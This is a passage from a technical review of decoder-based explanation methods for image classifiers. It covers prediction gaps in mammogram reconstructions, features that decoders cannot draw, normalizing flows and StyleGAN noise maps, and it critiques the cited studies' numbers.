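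With the autoencoders, the AUC for telling benign from malignant lesions hardly changed, yet 10% to 16% of the predictions flipped. The VQ-VAE-GAN flipped about 70 of the 520 predictions. Accuracy stayed the same, so about 35 diagnoses must have gone from right to wrong and another 35 from wrong to right. The VAE-GAN flipped about 58, of which 26 went from right to wrong.

Bertrand and Cardei call agreement the least informative of their measures, because the flips fall on borderline cases and leave the ranking intact. That is reasonable for judging whether a set of reconstructions still contains the diagnostic information. But an explanation concerns one patient, and an error for that patient isn't offset by an opposite error for another. With the VQ-VAE-GAN, about one explanation in seven would start from an image that the classifier diagnoses differently from the patient's own, even though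 the model's reconstructions are almost indistinguishable from the originals by SSIM.

The AUC results also do not rule out small losses. Bertrand and Cardei conclude that the autoencoders preserve the diagnosis to within measurement noise, but with 271 masses the noise is considerable, and the interval for the VAE-GAN includes a drop of up to 0.035. The intervals for the lesion-type classifier are much narrower. For that classifier, the VQ-VAE-GAN caused a small loss whose interval excludes zero, although Bertrand and Cardei write that all the autoencoder intervals include zero.

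Their interpretation of the diffusion results also goes somewhat further than the data support. The AUC for masses fell to 0.461, and they interpret a value below 0.5 as evidence that the reconstructions systematically mislead the classifier. But applying the interval for the change to the original AUC of 0.802 gives a range of roughly 0.38 to 0.54, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The evidence is stronger at a strength of 0.7, where the AUC fell to about 0.38. They suggest that the diffusion model loses fine texture, but losing information should by itself only push the AUC towards 0.5. For the AUC to fall below that, the model must have generated something that reverses the ranking.

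### One similarity score does not determine the harm

Bertrand and Cardei also ran the diffusion model at seven strengths, with these results for all lesions on the benign-or-malignant task:

| Strength | LPIPS | SSIM | Same prediction | AUC change | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.866 | 73.5% | +0.004 | 0.181 |
| 0.10 | 0.398 | 0.700 | 66.0% | −0.013 | 0.207 |
| 0.15 | 0.433 | 0.646 | 66.3% | −0.020 | 0.214 |
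| 0.20 | 0.468 | 0.591 | 66.0% | −0.062 | 0.209 |
| 0.35 | 0.526 | 0.501 | 61.3% | −0.166 | 0.220 |
| 0.50 | 0.584 | 0.408 | 60.4% | −0.227 | 0.214 |
| 0.70 | 0.651 | 0.342 | 53.5% | −0.292 | 0.225 |

(The AUC change at 0.5 differs from the −0.253 in the main comparison, possibly because SDEdit drew new random noise.)

The AUC falls steadily as LPIPS rises, and Bertrand and Cardei conclude that the damage depends on the similarity a reconstructor achieves and is not inherent to reconstruction. The data support this conclusion for the AUC of this one diffusion model. But at a strength of 0.05, where LPIPS was already four times the VQ-VAE-GAN's, more than a quarter of the predictions had flipped and the probability shift had reached four-fifths of its final value, even though the AUC had not dropped at all. An LPIPS of 0.26 could therefore be acceptable for preserving the AUC but not for explaining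 individual predictions.

All the points with an LPIPS above 0.08 come from the same diffusion model, which Bertrand and Cardei trained from scratch on fewer than 2,500 crops. The sweep therefore can't separate the effect of the errors' size from the effect of their type. A VAE with an LPIPS of 0.26 would probably make blurrier images, which could harm a classifier more or less depending on how much it relies on fine detail.

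### How much of the attribution maps survived

To measure how well explanations were preserved, Bertrand and Cardei compared attribution maps for the original and the reconstruction, using SSIM and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. They produced the maps with two methods, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both combine the activations in the classifier's last convolutional block with the gradients of its output. Grad-CAM++ gives each channel a single weight, while HiResCAM multiplies activations and gradients position by position.

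| Reconstructor | HiResCAM: cosine | HiResCAM: SSIM | Grad-CAM++: cosine | Grad-CAM++: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GAN | 0.835 | 0.635 | 0.899 | 0.762 |
| VQ-VAE-GAN | 0.782 | 0.585 | 0.869 | 0.718 |
| Diffusion | 0.511 | 0.367 | 0.713 | 0.526 |

The VAE-GAN's images had an SSIM of 0.989 with the originals, but the maps for those images reached only 0.64 to 0.76. The paper's abstract describes explanations at this level as preserved, while its results section calls them "only moderately preserved", which fits the numbers better.

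Cosine similarities need careful interpretation because maps with no negative values, such as those from Grad-CAM++, can score high even when they differ substantially. For example, a uniformly bright map and one that is bright in one half and black in the other have a cosine similarity of 0.71, about the same as the diffusion model's score. The study would have needed a reference, such as the similarity between maps for two unrelated lesions, to show how much of a score reflects shared evidence. The flipped predictions may also lower the scores, since each map explains the class the classifier predicted. If the class differs between the original and the reconstruction, the comparison is between evidence for "benign" and evidence for "malignant".

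Bertrand and Cardei consider map similarity the more sensitive indicator because it separates the two autoencoders when the AUC does not. But agreement and probability shift are also better for the VAE-GAN on every task, so the decision measures are more informative than the AUC alone suggests. Both map methods use gradients at the same layer. Bertrand and Cardei acknowledge that methods that cover parts of the image and record the change in output could give different results.

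### Help from the label and from a shortcut

Two design features may have made the reconstructions better than those available to most explanation methods. All three reconstructors received the lesion's class label as an extra input, with a separate reconstructor for each classification stage. At the benign-or-malignant stage, a reconstructor could in principle use the label to add typical signs of malignancy to malignant lesions, which would keep the AUC from falling even if the original signs were lost. An explainer working on a new patient would not have the true label.

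The experiment gives no direct evidence that this happened. The diffusion model also received the label, but its AUC collapsed, so the label alone was not enough to preserve the ranking. The autoencoders reproduced the images so closely that the label could add little. Reconstructing the test crops with the wrong label and comparing the predictions would show whether the label had an effect.

The other feature, a skip connection in both autoencoders, probably matters more. It carries spatial detail from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the code, so the output depends on the original image as well as on z. The copies are excellent as a result, but an explanation that edits the code can change only what the code controls. The larger prediction gaps of Cohen and colleagues' X-ray autoencoder are likely a better guide to a decoder that works from the code alone.

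### Coarse and fine distinctions

The "diagnostic gap" in the paper's title is preservation on a coarse task (mass or calcification) minus preservation on a fine one (benign or malignant). Bertrand and Cardei stated in advance that the gap would be controllable if it varied with image similarity, and that fine distinctions would be inherently more vulnerable if it stayed positive even for very accurate reconstructions.

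The gap in agreement between the coarse and fine tasks was 8.7 percentage points for the VAE-GAN, 10.0 for the VQ-VAE-GAN and 8.8 for diffusion. It barely changed across a twentyfold range of LPIPS, which by the paper's own criterion means that fine distinctions are inherently more vulnerable. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the gap depends on fidelity. The AUC results support that conclusion, since the gap in AUC change was about zero for both autoencoders and 0.15 for diffusion. When measured by probability shift, the gap under diffusion reversed, with a larger shift for the coarse task (0.304) than for the fine one (0.218).

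A simpler explanation for the steady gap in agreement may be how confident each classifier was to begin with, rather than how fine the visual detail is. The lesion-type classifier is usually confident, so few of its predictions are close enough to the threshold for a small change to flip them. The benign-or-malignant classifiers are less certain and have more borderline cases.

### Generated healthy images as baselines

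A path attribution can use a decoder and still explain the original image. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues generate a healthy version of each patient's scan and use it as the baseline for integrated gradients. The path is a straight line in pixel space from the generated scan to the real one, so there is no prediction gap at either end. But any pixel the decoder reproduces wrongly differs between the baseline and the input, and can receive attribution that should go to the disease.

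They tested this on recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, chest X-rays with air around a collapsed lung, and brain scans with tumours. Their main measure is the share of attribution outside the region annotators marked as diseased. The table gives this share for baselines from a VAE and two alternatives.

| Attribution outside the marked region | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
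| Black baseline, real scan | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Healthy VAE baseline, real scan | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy VAE baseline, reconstructed scan | 80% | 96% | 84% |

The last row uses a version of medXGAN's latent integrated gradients adapted to the study's VAE. It has the same healthy baseline and the same kind of straight line as the row above, but the line ends at x̂ instead of x. This change alone moved 8 percentage points of the attribution out of the marked region on two datasets and 23 on the brain scans. For these VAEs, explaining the reconstruction gave a clearly different result from explaining the original image.

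It is harder to tell whether the explanation was less faithful, because a classifier may use evidence that the annotators did not mark. Geiger and colleagues removed everything outside the marked regions from ordinary attribution maps, then replaced image pixels in the order of importance given by the maps. If the classifier relied on the marked regions, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not do so consistently. They point out that the classifier may use information from outside those regions, or that the replaced pixels may have disrupted its predictions. Overlap with the marked region therefore measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

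The study also derives a limit on the harm from a poor baseline. If b* is the perfect healthy version of the scan, identical to x except for the disease, then for any other baseline b

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; b*)‖ ≤ (½M‖x − b*‖ + G) · ‖b − b*‖

where M limits how fast the classifier's gradient can change and G limits the size of its entries. Like the Lipschitz bound on the prediction gap, this gives only a worst case. To see what happens in practice, Geiger and colleagues pasted artificial tumours into healthy brain scans, so that the untouched scan was the perfect baseline. As they moved the baseline away from it, first to the generated scans and then to a black image, the attribution maps became steadily worse. Adding noise to the generated baselines had the same effect on all three real datasets.

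Real patients have no perfect baseline, so they looked instead at whether more realistic generated scans went with better maps. In five of six combinations of dataset and generator, less realistic scans tended to go with more attribution outside the marked region. The exception was the diffusion model on chest X-rays, the dataset on which they report the least convincing healthy images. They measured realism as a distance between sets of images. The VAE's healthy X-rays were 388 from real healthy ones, nearly as far as real diseased X-rays (414), while two sets of real healthy X-rays were 21 apart. Baselines of this quality did no better than a blurred copy of the patient's X-ray, with which 87% of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

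The realism measure also has a weakness, because it compares images using the internal features of the classifier being explained. The VAE's search for a healthy version of a scan targets an image that the same classifier labels normal with 99% confidence. A generated scan could therefore score as realistic because it fools the classifier, as an adversarial example does, without looking like a healthy patient's scan.

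## Features the decoder cannot draw

An explanation that works through a generative model leaves out any feature that affects the classifier's output but that the decoder cannot produce from any latent code. The explanation can therefore be wrong even when the reconstruction is perfect.

### The directions in which a decoded image can move

The decoder range is the set {D(z)} over all latent codes z. The decoder's Jacobian J describes how a decoded image can move when its code changes slightly. For a code of k numbers and an image of d pixel values, J is a table with d rows and k columns, where column j lists how fast each pixel value changes as the j-th number in the code rises. A small change δ in the code changes the image by Jδ, a weighted sum of the columns, so the image can move only in directions that combine them.

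Even large modern codes have far fewer dimensions than the images they encode. *KVAE* (2026) lists the code sizes of FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, two image generators from Black Forest Labs. Both shrink the image eightfold in height and width. At each remaining position, FLUX.1 stores 16 numbers and FLUX.2 stores 32. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 values. FLUX.1 encodes it as 16,384 numbers, or one for every 12 values, and FLUX.2 uses one for every six.

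Latent shift and similar methods follow the gradient of the output with respect to the code. By the chain rule,

∂f(D(z))/∂z = Jᵀ∇f

where ∇f is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels. Now split ∇f into a part g∥ that is a combination of J's columns and a part g⊥ that is perpendicular to all of them. Each entry of Jᵀg⊥ is the dot product of g⊥ with one column, which is zero, so

Jᵀ∇f = Jᵀg∥ + Jᵀg⊥ = Jᵀg∥

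The explanation therefore contains no trace of g⊥, however large it is.

A small step of size η along the latent gradient changes the image by about ηJJᵀ∇f, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, which studies how attackers recover private training faces from a face classifier. They note that JJᵀ is a true projection only if the columns of J are perpendicular and have length 1. Otherwise the decoder also reweights the features it can draw. For example, suppose f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ and the decoder is D(z) = (10z₁, z₂). The latent gradient is (10, 3), and the image moves in the direction (100, 3). The image changes almost entirely in x₁, although the classifier is three times as sensitive to x₂.

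### A wrong explanation with no reconstruction error

A decoder that draws only x₁ has the form D(z) = (z, 0). With the same classifier, this decoder loses three-quarters of the classifier's output for the input (1, 1). But it reproduces the input (1, 0) exactly, so the reconstruction error and the prediction gap are both zero for that input.

Suppose a user asks what would raise the output by 3, from 1 to 4. The shortest such change is (0.3, 0.9), which follows the gradient (1, 3) and has a length of about 0.95. x₂ contributes 2.7 of the increase and x₁ only 0.3. The decoder cannot change x₂, so the only change it can produce that reaches 4 is (3, 0), which is more than three times as long. The resulting counterfactual, (4, 0), does score 4, but it attributes the whole increase to x₁ and hides x₂, the feature with the larger effect.

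Peng and colleagues measure how much of a gradient lies in the decoder's directions with an alignment score:

cos φ = ‖g∥‖ / ‖∇f‖

For a linear model, the shortest change that the decoder can draw is 1/cos φ times as long as the shortest change of any kind. In the example, cos φ is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

Using the VAE from Stable Diffusion, Peng and colleagues computed scores of about 0.15 and 0.18 for two ordinary face classifiers. If the classifiers were linear near each image, a change this decoder could draw would have to be about six times as long as the shortest change with the same effect on the classifier. A random direction scores about √(k/d) on average. The VAE turns a 64-by-64 colour image into 256 numbers, which gives √(256/12,288), or 0.14. The classifiers' gradients therefore score only slightly higher than random directions. The score alone cannot show whether the rest of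 the gradient is noise or reflects features that the decoder fails to draw.

### An explaining autoencoder that is too small

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues tested the effect of a decoder's capacity directly in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020). Their classifier sorts small greyscale Fashion-MNIST images into t-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy. They explain it with a VAE whose code has six numbers. They train the VAE to match the real images and to use two of the numbers, α, to control the classifier's output, leaving the other four, β, to represent everything else.

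One experiment varied the number of filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer from 8 to 64, which raised the decoder's size from 4,937 to 154,177 parameters. The smallest VAEs could not both strongly affect the classifier and match the data well. With 8 filters, changing a number in α still changed the classification and changing one in β did not, but the decoded images only weakly resembled the clothes in the dataset. A user who checked only whether the explanation could flip the prediction would have missed this poor resemblance.

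O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest using the mutual information I(α; Y) as a numerical certificate of sufficient capacity. It measures how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the classifier's output Y. With three classes, it cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.10. Their VAE reached 1.03, and they derive from this that α predicts the output with less than 5% error and so explains at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour.

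That conclusion holds only for decoded images, because the calculation never runs the classifier on real ones. In the two-feature example, the decoder takes a single number, z, which completely determines f(D(z)). A certificate of this kind would therefore reach its maximum value even though x₂ is missing.

### Objects that vanish from generated scenes

Photographs of rooms and streets contain many objects, so a generator can omit some and still produce a convincing scene. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured this in early GANs. They used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 real bedroom photographs and 10,000 generated ones. They then compared the average area of each class (μ) and how the areas vary together (Σ):

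distance = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

where g stands for generated images and t for training images. The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, against 5.6 between two samples of real bedrooms. Even StyleGAN, the best of the three, drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

A generator that rarely draws people may still be able to draw them. To find out, Bau and colleagues searched for codes that reproduce particular photographs containing the missing objects. Searching through all 15 layers of Progressive GAN failed even on images that the GAN itself had made. They therefore searched for an input to only the later layers, called G_f. The full generator G produces every image through G_f, so G cannot draw anything that G_f cannot. This search recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so large errors on photographs are unlikely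 to come from the search.

The GAN left out the missing objects rather than drawing them badly, so its reconstruction showed a church without the large figure or the fence in front of it. Someone reading an explanation would notice a smear where a person had stood, but could easily miss the omission because the empty churchyard looks like an ordinary photograph.

Bau and colleagues also tried photographs unlike the training data. The bedroom GAN redrew a dining table with a white tablecloth to resemble a bed with a white sheet, and it reconstructed outdoor scenes poorly. The church GAN lost some architectural styles while keeping the overall geometry. G_f may be able to draw slightly more than these examples show. The search penalised inputs far from those that the early layers produce, so it could have missed an unusual input that would produce the object.

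Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison for four diffusion models and 32,000 visual concepts. They had each model generate images from the captions of 10,000 web images. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to the features of an image-recognition network to measure how strongly each concept was present in the generated images and the originals. All four models suppressed more concepts than they exaggerated. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and rare concepts tended to fare worst.

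Some omissions were specific to one model. Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. Stable Diffusion 1.5's pattern of errors correlated strongly with version 2.1's (0.82) but much less with PixArt's (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46). Repeating an explanation with an unrelated generator could therefore reveal some omissions, though not those that all generators share. The method also misses any concept that the recognition network represents poorly.

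These findings are about complete text-to-image systems, in which a denoising network produces a code and a VAE decoder turns it into an image. If a bird feeder is missing, the denoiser may never have produced a suitable code, even though the decoder could render the feeder from the code of a real photograph. Explanations that make small changes to E(x) depend only on what the decoder can render, while those that use the denoiser to make the changes also depend on what it tends to produce.

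### What current decoders lose

Recent benchmarks test decoders by encoding and decoding images with fine detail. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used 6,000 images with about 76,000 words that a text-recognition program could read correctly in the originals, and counted how many the program could still read after decoding. The table gives the results for small words, with plain resizing as the upper limit.

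| Small words still readable | 256 × 256 pixels | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 86% | 93% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 7% | 17% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36% | 57% | 75% |
| FLUX.1 | 51% | 70% | 84% |

Large words remained readable much more often, with 71% still readable at the lowest resolution with Stable Diffusion XL and 95% with FLUX.1. Small faces degraded as small words did. On a scale where 1 means a face-recognition network detects no difference, they scored 0.18 with Stable Diffusion XL and 0.52 with FLUX.1, compared with 0.85 for resizing.

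Ordinary similarity measures can favor a decoder that is worse at drawing a particular feature. At 256 by 256 pixels, the decoder UniTok kept 13.5% of small words readable and VA-VAE kept only 6.9%, yet VA-VAE had the better LPIPS score (0.16 against 0.20, where lower is better).

*i1* (2026) compares three VAEs on pages of text and finds that those of FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image reproduce the characters faithfully, while VA-VAE distorts them. It suggests this may be because VA-VAE was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that contains few text-rich images. But VA-VAE also shrinks images sixteenfold in each dimension, and Wu and colleagues found that such compression matters more than the training data. Reducing it from sixteenfold to eightfold raised the share of readable small words from 0.02% to 3.0%, while adding 230,000 text-rich images to ImageNet raised the share only from 3.0%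 to 3.4%.

A newer decoder supports their view. *RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a VAE trained on ImageNet alone, with eightfold compression and 32 numbers per position. Part of its training required a second decoder to recover the image from codes corrupted with noise. Its accuracy at reproducing small text was 16.9 percentage points higher than FLUX.1's, so text-rich training images are evidently not essential.

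Current decoders omit less than those of a few years ago. On a benchmark of 3,042 document images, *KVAE* reports text scores of about 0.95 for FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 and 0.98 for its own VAE, where 1 means that the recognised text is identical. But high averages on documents do not guarantee that every small mark survives. According to *VTBench* (2025), textures, edges and objects of only a few pixels are often the first details to disappear when an encoder's code is limited to a fixed set of values. Text is also unusually easy to test because software can read it, and there is no equally convenient reader for scanner marks or tissue textures.

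### What an audit can miss

People often use counterfactuals to look for shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. Suppose one hospital treats unusually sick patients and stamps a small marker in the corner of its X-rays. A classifier could learn to associate the marker with disease. Suppose also that the explainer's decoder cannot draw the marker.

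If a patient's X-ray has the marker, reconstruction removes it, and the prediction falls before anyone edits the code. This prediction gap is a warning. If the X-ray has no marker, the reconstruction can be perfect and the gap zero, as with the input (1, 0). Adding a marker might be the easiest way to raise the prediction, but the decoder cannot draw one, so the edit has to change something else, perhaps by enlarging the heart, and the auditor sees a sensible medical change with no sign of the shortcut.

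More counterfactuals from the same decoder would not help the auditor tell whether the classifier uses the marker. The marker would be missing from all of them either way, so by Bayes' rule its absence should not change the auditor's opinion. Likewise, if the decoder always smooths away a texture, the texture's absence from every counterfactual is not evidence that the classifier ignores it.

The auditor can test a suspected shortcut without a decoder by pasting the marker into ordinary X-rays and running the classifier again. This works only if someone has already thought of the marker, whereas counterfactuals are appealing because they can reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

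### Whether the missing part is only noise

Peng and colleagues consider g⊥ worth losing in their face attacks and call its removal denoising. Ordinary classifiers' gradients look like static, and adversarial examples exploit such directions. Peng and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of each image, which should cancel erratic components. In one test, this raised an attack's success rate from 81.5% to 93.8%, so part of what they removed was probably noise. But the attack succeeds when it generates a recognisable face, which the GAN can already draw, so the test provides no evidence about features of real photographs that the GAN cannot draw.

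The reply is sound only if the decoder range covers the real data. Let v be the difference between two similar real images. To a first approximation, the classifier's outputs for them differ by

∇f · v = g∥ · v + g⊥ · v

If v is always a combination of J's columns, the last term is zero, and discarding g⊥ hides no effect on real predictions. But g⊥ can influence those predictions if v also has a part outside those directions. In the two-feature example, sensitivity to x₂ is irrelevant if x₂ is 0 for every real input. If x₂ is 1 for some patients, it would be a mistake to call that sensitivity noise, because the classifier scores those patients 3 points higher.

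The evidence suggests that decoders often can't draw everything that appears in real images. Many lose small words in photographs, for example. In Cohen and colleagues' X-ray experiments, one classifier lost most of its ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones when it was given reconstructed images, so the autoencoder had probably discarded more than noise.

Peng and colleagues ran a more direct test, though they designed it for another purpose. They retrained a face classifier to respond more to directions that the Stable Diffusion VAE can draw.

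| Alignment score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.175 (original classifier) | 96.5% |
| 0.253 | 94.9% |
| 0.339 | 93.8% |
| 0.406 | 91.8% |

The classifier's accuracy fell by almost 5 points when it gave up the other directions, which suggests that they carried more than noise. Some of the loss may have come from training for two goals at once. A code of 256 numbers also leaves little room for facial detail, so a larger code might have reduced the loss.

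### Paths through observed examples

When path attribution runs through real examples, as in the genotype method of Niwarthana and colleagues, it isn't limited to what a decoder can generate. Their classifier predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Each variant has the value 0, 1 or 2, and the network converts each value into a learned vector. It has no vector for a value such as 0.5, so the path has to run between the learned vectors.

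The method links every genotype in the training data to its five nearest neighbours, measuring distance by the number of variants that differ. It then picks a healthy person as the baseline and finds the shortest route through these links to the patient. It joins the vectors of successive people on the route with straight segments and adds up gradients along them. It repeats this for several healthy baselines and averages the scores.

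The gradient's step-to-step variance along the route was about a tenth of that along a straight line, and the two methods agreed on only 38 of the 100 most important variants. To test which method was better at finding influential variants, Niwarthana and colleagues planted 30 of them in synthetic data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.018, when the variants interacted and the training set had 2,000 people, the route scored 0.57 and the straight line 0.31. When the variants acted independently, the scores were nearly equal (0.62 and 0.61).

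The approach needs dense data. With 200 people in the synthetic training set, the route's score fell to 0.19. The real study had only 217 people in total, so Niwarthana and colleagues treat its rankings as weak evidence about individual variants. To measure density, they compared how many variants separated a person from the nearest neighbour and from the baseline. The averages were 198 and 612, a ratio of 0.32. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the data offered no useful intermediate points between a person and the baseline.

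Everyone on the route must also match the patient and the baseline at every variant where those two agree, so that these variants get no credit. On average, the two agree at 1,042 variants, while even nearest neighbours in the group differ at 198. Few people therefore seem likely to qualify, although the reported average route has 4.1 steps. When no route exists, the method falls back to the direct line and loses its advantage.

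For genotypes, keeping the unobserved stretches of a path between people short appears to reduce the harm. A path through real X-rays would preserve the markers that a decoder drops, but two patients' X-rays differ at almost every pixel, and an image halfway between them would show two overlapping ribcages.

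## Why accurate reconstruction is not sufficient

Accuracy can't be the only goal for a decoder, even though a more accurate one is the obvious remedy when small words or hospital markers are missing from its reconstructions. Consider a decoder whose code has one number for every pixel value and which returns that code unchanged, D(z) = z. It reproduces every image perfectly, so its prediction gap is always zero, and it can draw every feature. But latent shift with this decoder only nudges each pixel along the classifier's gradient, which is a standard way to make an adversarial example.

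Edits made through a decoder are readable because the decoder makes some changes easier than others. Reconstruction involves no edits, so reconstruction error does not directly measure which edits are easy.

### Larger codes for chest X-rays

Cohen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the size of the code in their X-ray autoencoder. They used each version to explain the same classifier's predictions of an enlarged heart. With a large code, latent shift produced spotty changes around the heart without clearly making it larger or smaller, and the video frames did not transition smoothly. With a smaller code, the heart itself changed size. When the code was too small, the decoder lost fine structures such as the ribs. They chose a code with about one number for every 11 pixels of the classifier's 224-by-224 input.

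The trivial decoder D(z) = z suggests why the spots appear. A larger code adds columns to the decoder's Jacobian, so more of the classifier's sensitivity to individual pixels can reach the edited image. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also compared their attribution maps with boxes that experts had drawn around the heart. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the map and box share divided by the total area they cover. They kept only the strongest pixels of each map, as many as the box contained, so a map with half of these pixels inside the box scores 1/3. Larger codes gave higher IoU even though the explanations looked worse. Spots inside the box raise the score whether or not they resemble a change in the disease.

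Late in training, IoU fell while the reconstruction error on held-out X-rays kept falling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that learning the last small details made the code worse at controlling large features. If IoU is a fair measure of explanation quality, the explanations got worse as reconstruction improved. Even if it isn't, the images looked worse for the codes that reconstructed best. These results don't support choosing a decoder by its reconstruction error alone.

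The evidence is thin, however. The main text states that larger codes raised IoU, but the caption of the supporting plot reports "no strong trend for IoU", and the plot covers only 10 X-rays. Cohen and colleagues themselves also judged how the explanations looked, since their two radiologists saw explanations from only one autoencoder.

### Perfect reconstruction with an invertible flow

A normalizing flow is a generative model that consists entirely of invertible steps. Its encoder is the exact inverse of its decoder, E = D⁻¹, and its code has as many numbers as the image has values. Training pushes the codes of real images towards a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian with density q_Z. The flow then assigns each image the density

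q(x) = q_Z(D⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂D⁻¹(x)/∂x|

where the determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space near x. Training raises this density on the training images.

In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) use flows to explain classifiers of digits, faces and chest X-rays. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse.) They compute an image's code, move it in small steps along the gradient of the target class's probability until that probability exceeds 0.99, and decode the result.

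When inversion is exact, the reconstruction is the original image, so there is no prediction gap, and attributions along a decoded path would sum to the correct total. The decoder's range also contains every possible image, so no feature lies outside it.

A normalizing flow trained on X-rays reconstructs television static or an adversarial example as perfectly as an X-ray from its training data. It would do so even with random, untrained weights. Zero reconstruction error therefore doesn't show whether the flow has learned what real images look like, or whether an edited code will decode to a realistic image.

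A flow has zero reconstruction error whether or not it has been trained well, so the realism of its explanations has to come from the training. With any decoder, a small gradient step in latent space moves the input in the direction JJᵀ∇f, where J is the decoder's Jacobian and f is the classifier. Suppose the data have two independent Gaussian features, x₁ with a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.01, and f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂. A well-trained flow could be D(z) = (z₁, 0.01z₂), which moves the input in the direction (1, 0.0003). The trivial flow D(z) = z moves it in the direction (1, 3), which quickly leads to values of x₂ that almost never occur in the data.

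Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the flow closely matches the data, and the data form a thin layer around a curved surface, the part of each step that leaves the surface shrinks to zero as the layer gets thinner. They tested this on points along a helix, with a classifier that separates the upper half from the lower. Across 1,000 counterfactuals, the median distance from the helix was 0.01 with steps in latent space and 2.34 with steps taken directly on the inputs.

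Their experiments on faces also show that a flow's code for an image can reveal that the image is adversarial, even though the flow reconstructs it exactly. Adversarial examples were farther from the training images than ordinary photographs were when distance was measured between codes, but not when it was measured in pixels.

The theorem offers little protection against counterfactual paths that cross a hole in the data. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) trained a flow on points from a curved sheet with a hole in the middle. A flow reshapes a Gaussian, which has no hole, by stretching and squeezing space without tearing it. The trained flow represented the hole poorly, and counterfactual paths ran straight through it. The theorem shows that steps leaving the sheet sideways are suppressed, but a path reaches the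 hole by moving along the sheet.

Flows also need a lot of memory because every layer is as large as the image. For high-resolution images, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore use GANs and autoencoders, which can't be inverted exactly. Their proof for these models assumes that the decoder can generate all the data, but decoded images have missing objects and unreadable words, which puts that assumption in doubt.

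### Detail stored outside the code

A decoder can also reconstruct an image well because detail reaches it through an input other than the latent code. In the generator StyleGAN, the latent code normally controls the content of the image. At each resolution, StyleGAN also adds noise maps, which are grids of random values that normally supply only fine random detail.

Bethge, Bartz and colleagues (2020), in *One Model to Reconstruct Them All*, trained an encoder to predict both inputs for a StyleGAN that had learned to generate faces. The generator's weights stayed fixed, and the encoder also saw only faces. With the second version of StyleGAN and a separate code for each layer, the reconstructions had these scores:

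| Images | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Bedrooms | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Churches | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| Cats | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the means and covariances of their features in an image classifier called Inception. A lower value means the sets are more alike. By both measures, a model trained only on faces reproduced bedrooms slightly better than faces, whereas Bau and colleagues' GANs failed to reproduce many unfamiliar photographs.

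The noise maps account for the difference. They contained a recognisable copy of the input image, and the largest map has one value for every pixel. Scaling a map changed the output's colours and contrast as well as its detail. The latent code supplied little more than some basic colours. When Bethge and colleagues interpolated between two images, the result looked like one photograph fading into the other.

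Latent shift edits the code, so with this model it could change little except those colours. An auditor might conclude that the classifier responds to colour, when the method could not have changed shape. Editing the noise maps too would allow changes to shape, but it would also give the method nearly pixel-level control and make adversarial examples easy to produce again. The skip connections in Bertrand and Cardei's mammogram autoencoders create a similar problem.

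Bethge and colleagues partly restored the code's role by training in two stages. They first switched off the predicted noise maps, so that the code had to represent the image, and then trained the noise maps to add what was missing. The code then captured the coarse structure, and interpolations looked more reasonable, but the reconstructions were worse than those from ordinary training. In a single-encoder variant that needed less computation, the code lost its meaning again during the second stage unless they tuned the learning rates carefully.

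### Codes that the encoder never produced

Reconstruction tests the decoder only on codes from the encoder. A counterfactual is decoded from an altered code, which the encoder might not produce for any image. Researchers have studied a similar mismatch in latent diffusion image generators, where the decoder also receives codes that no encoder produced.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, trained diffusion models on the codes of 13 autoencoders. The autoencoders with better reconstructions tended to give worse generated images. The correlations ranged from −0.72 to −0.85, depending on the generator and the reconstruction measure (pixel error, SSIM or LPIPS). Reconstruction FID had a weak negative correlation with the quality of the generated images.

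One proposal is to measure the decoder between codes instead. For each image, the method takes the image's code and the nearest other code, averages them, and decodes the midpoint. It then computes the FID between all the decoded midpoints and real images. This interpolated FID correlated with the FID of generated images at 0.82 to 0.92.

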